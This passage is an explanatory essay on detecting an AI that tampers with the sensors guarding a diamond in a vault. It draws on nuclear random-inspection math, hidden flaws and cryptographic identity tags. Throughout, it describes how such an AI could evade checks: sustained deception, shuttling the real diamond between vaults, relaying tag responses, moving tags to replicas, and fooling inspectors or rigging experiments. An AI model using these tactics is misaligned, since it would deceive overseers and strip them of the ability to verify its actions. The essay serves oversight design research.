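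In their example, an operator has understated the plant's capacity by 20 percent and uses the difference to make undeclared uranium. Producing 75 kilograms of uranium-235 this way takes 19 days, and throughout that time undeclared cylinders are connected to the plant, where an inspector could see them. The operator stops during the announced annual inspection, which lasts two weeks, so the 19 days fall somewhere in the other 351. With r random inspections,

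detection probability = 1 − (1 − 19/351)^r

Each inspection has a 5.4 percent chance of falling on one of the 19 days. Twelve inspections give a 49 percent chance of detection and 13 give 51 percent, so the inspectors need 13 for a better than even chance. If they announced all 13 dates, the operator could disconnect the cylinders before each visit. Boyer and colleagues note that inspectors were already visiting such plants as many as 17 to 21 times a year without being able to detect this kind of production.

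The result depends heavily on how long the evidence stays in view. The same formula gives these figures for other periods:

| Days on which an inspector could see the evidence | Chance of detection with 13 inspections | Inspections needed for a 50 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 76% | 7 |
| 19 | 51% | 13 |
| 5 | 17% | 49 |
| 1 | 4% | 243 |

A more capable agent would probably need less time to tamper, so an inspection schedule that works against one AI system may be far too infrequent for its successor. This matters most when the agent can put everything back afterward. If it instead takes the diamond and hides the empty pedestal behind a false image, the next inspector to walk in will see that the diamond is gone.

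The 50 percent is a design target, not a measured success rate, and the calculation assumes that inspectors recognize a violation when they see one. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists several ways a plant's operator can try to prevent that, including tampering with surveillance equipment, substituting dummy fuel and borrowing material from another plant during an inspection. To catch borrowing, inspectors can visit several plants at once. An AI that guarded ten vaults might in the same way move one real diamond to whichever vault was due for a visit, and simultaneous inspections would expose this.

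Even short notice gives an operator some time to hide things. Centrifuge plant operators had agreed to let inspectors into the centrifuge halls within two hours. Boyer and colleagues would use cameras to cover the interval between the announcement and the inspectors' arrival, so that nobody could remove a cylinder unseen. In the vault, those cameras would have to be outside the AI's control.

Their scheme also makes the operator commit to a daily record of what is in the plant before learning whether anyone will come to check. The operator enters details such as cylinder weights and connection times into a tamper-resistant computer called a mailbox. *Field test of short-notice random inspections for inventory-change verification* describes the same arrangement at a fuel plant, where newly declared items must also stay available for an agreed time. Kumakura reports in *Modification of Short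 Notice Random Inspection approach for LEU fuel handling facility* that fuel plants in Japan use mailboxes with random inspections. Overseers of a vault could require the AI to record the diamond's weight every hour in a file it could not alter later, and weigh the diamond themselves at random times.

More inspections let the operator release material sooner. In Boyer and colleagues' calculations, the operator would have to hold each cylinder for 32 days with six inspections a year, or 11 days with 18. They favor 10 to 14 inspections a year as a compromise. Overseers who want to use or sell what an AI produces would face a similar choice between frequent checks and long delays.

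### Fooling the inspection

A human inspector is also a sensor, as Christiano and colleagues noted, so an agent can try to fool the inspector too. A person has some advantages over a camera, such as being able to pick up the diamond or think of a test on the spot. Overseers could ask the inspector to bring the diamond back in person instead of sending a message from the vault. This would make it harder for the AI to incapacitate the inspector and forge the report, but the overseers would still depend on the inspector getting out.

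In the Alignment Research Center post, Christiano considers a more general kind of late check, in which the overseers run an experiment after the AI has acted. For example, another AI might guide them through building an X-ray machine that shows the room is empty. The experiment fails if the first AI has damaged the instruments that record the result beyond repair. It also fails if the first AI has tampered with the equipment that carries out the experiment, since the overseers may then see something quite different from what happened.

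The overseers might try to protect the experiment by using the same cameras and motors that the AI relies on, so that any sabotage would cripple the AI too. Christiano gives several reasons this might fail. The AI may have built other tools or copies of itself and no longer need the original equipment. It could also alter a camera so that people see an innocent video while the AI can still extract useful information from it. And it might sometimes be willing to tamper even if that made it less able to act.

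An experiment designed by an AI could create the problem it claims to reveal. If the AI can produce an alarming result even in a vault with no tampering, the alarm is worthless. The overseers might try counting steps, since exposing an existing fake should take fewer steps than creating one from nothing. Christiano describes a case where this fails. Suppose an AI can spend 10N + 100 steps on tampering to create a deception that takes N steps to undo. If it spends 200 steps, undoing the deception takes 10, far fewer than the 100 or more needed to tamper from scratch. If it spends 1,200 steps, undoing the deception takes 110, which can be more than tampering from scratch takes, so the step count no longer reveals the deception and the vault with the most tampering could look the safest.

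Overseers can stick to simple experiments they understand, such as carrying in a scale. Christiano worries that this would pit a human experimenter against a very powerful manipulator, and that there might be no simple experiment that is enough.

### A flaw the thief doesn't know about

Overseers can also use a secret feature of the object itself. Wentworth imagines a diamond with a tiny imperfection that a thief does not know about. If the thief puts up a screen with a picture of a diamond, the picture will presumably lack the imperfection. Overseers can then detect the change by comparing the picture with earlier readings that show the imperfection. Those readings serve as the held-out data, so the overseers don't need another camera.

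The check can use many details of the diamond instead of a single flaw. Wentworth suggests measuring how closely the details in earlier readings match those in the readings the predictor forecasts. Suppose there are ten independent details, each with four equally likely versions. If the real diamond stays in view, all ten will match. A thief who has to guess them has about a one in a million chance of getting them all right.

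Wentworth describes two cases where the method fails. In the first, the deception was in place from the start, so the overseers have never recorded the real diamond and the false picture can stay consistent with itself forever. Wentworth considers this case impossible to solve even in principle. In the second, the thief has the real diamond to work from, so he can reproduce every flaw in the right place.

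An AI that runs the vault is a harder opponent than Wentworth's ignorant thief. It has probably seen all the footage from S1, so it would know about any flaw that shows up there. The overseers would do better to photograph the diamond under a microscope before they bring it to the vault, and keep the pictures off any system that the AI can read. Even then, an AI with good enough instruments could inspect the diamond and copy what it found.

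### A diamond that proves its identity

A key can be harder to copy than a flaw, because a device can prove that it holds a key without revealing it. In an online discussion of ARC's work, a commenter proposed putting a security tag inside the diamond. The tag would contain a secret key and draw its power from incoming light. The overseers would send it challenges by laser and pick up its responses with a high-speed camera. Repeated correct responses would continuously prove the tag's identity.

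The commenter had in mind a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. One standard method, by the cryptographer Claus Schnorr, uses the remainders left after division. In a version with very small numbers, the tag's secret key is 7. Its public key, which everyone may know, is 13, the remainder when 2⁷ is divided by 23.

To begin a round, the tag picks a random number, say 4, and sends the remainder of 2⁴, which is 16. The overseers reply with a random challenge between 0 and 10, say 3. The tag calculates 4 + 3 × 7 = 25 and subtracts multiples of 11 to get 3, which it sends as its answer. (Multiples of 11 make no difference because 2¹¹ leaves a remainder of 1.) The overseers then check the answer against the public key:

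2³ = 8, and 16 × 13³ = 35,152, which also leaves 8 when divided by 23

An impostor without the key could guess the challenge and prepare a convincing first message to fit it, but the guess would be right only one time in 11. The chance of guessing ten challenges in a row is about one in 26 billion. With numbers this small, anyone could work out the key from the number 13. Real systems can use numbers hundreds of digits long, which makes working out the key impractical unless somebody finds a much faster method.

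However, the AI may not need the key if it can get hold of the tag. The commenter suggests that it could steal the diamond and extract the key, move the tag into a lookalike, or connect the tag to its system for faking the camera's picture. It would have to finish between two camera frames, or the overseers would notice the interruption. The commenter thinks none of this is physically impossible, but that a fast enough camera could make it extremely hard.

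A fast camera may not reveal that the AI has made the switch. If the real diamond is 10 meters away, relaying the laser's questions to it and the answers back adds only about 67 nanoseconds. A camera that takes a million pictures a second has 1,000 nanoseconds between frames, so it could easily miss the delay. To rule out this kind of relay, the overseers would have to time the answers much more precisely.

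Christiano replied that cryptography would be a relevant tool if safety came down to making sensors robust. He mentioned tamper-proof hardware that destroys its secrets when it detects trouble, and thought it quite plausible that such methods could protect sensors even against "wildly superhuman attackers". They would help a great deal against an AI that intercepts signals on their way to the overseers' computers. But he doubted that they would matter in the end, and said they still could not be relied on in the worst case.

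He saw the tagging step as the weak point. The proof shows that someone has access to the tag, not that the tag is still in the diamond. Hardware that erases its key when someone cuts it out would help, but it needs a sensor to detect the cutting. If the AI can fool that sensor, it can move the tag to a replica with the key intact. So the overseers have to protect a much smaller sensor inside the diamond instead of a camera. The smaller sensor may well be easier to protect, but cryptography doesn't protect it.

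### Keys and hiding places

Unlike a hidden camera, the tag still works if the AI knows everything about the vault except the key. Randomly placed sensors also follow this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, but an agent that can cover every site doesn't need to learn which sites have them. An agent without the tag can't try every key in the same way, because it can give only one answer to each challenge and a wrong answer exposes it.

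A random inspection date is somewhere in between. The agent can defeat a surprise inspection without knowing the date by keeping up the deception every day, just as it can defeat hidden cameras by covering every site. But the overseers can draw a new date after each visit without touching anything in the vault, whereas moving a camera may reveal where it is.

A key is useful only if it can be attached to something. The commenter was unsure whether the idea could work for much beyond a diamond in a vault. The EPA could put a tag in an air monitor to prove that the readings came from that device, but the tag would not show whether the air was just as clean on days when the monitor was off.
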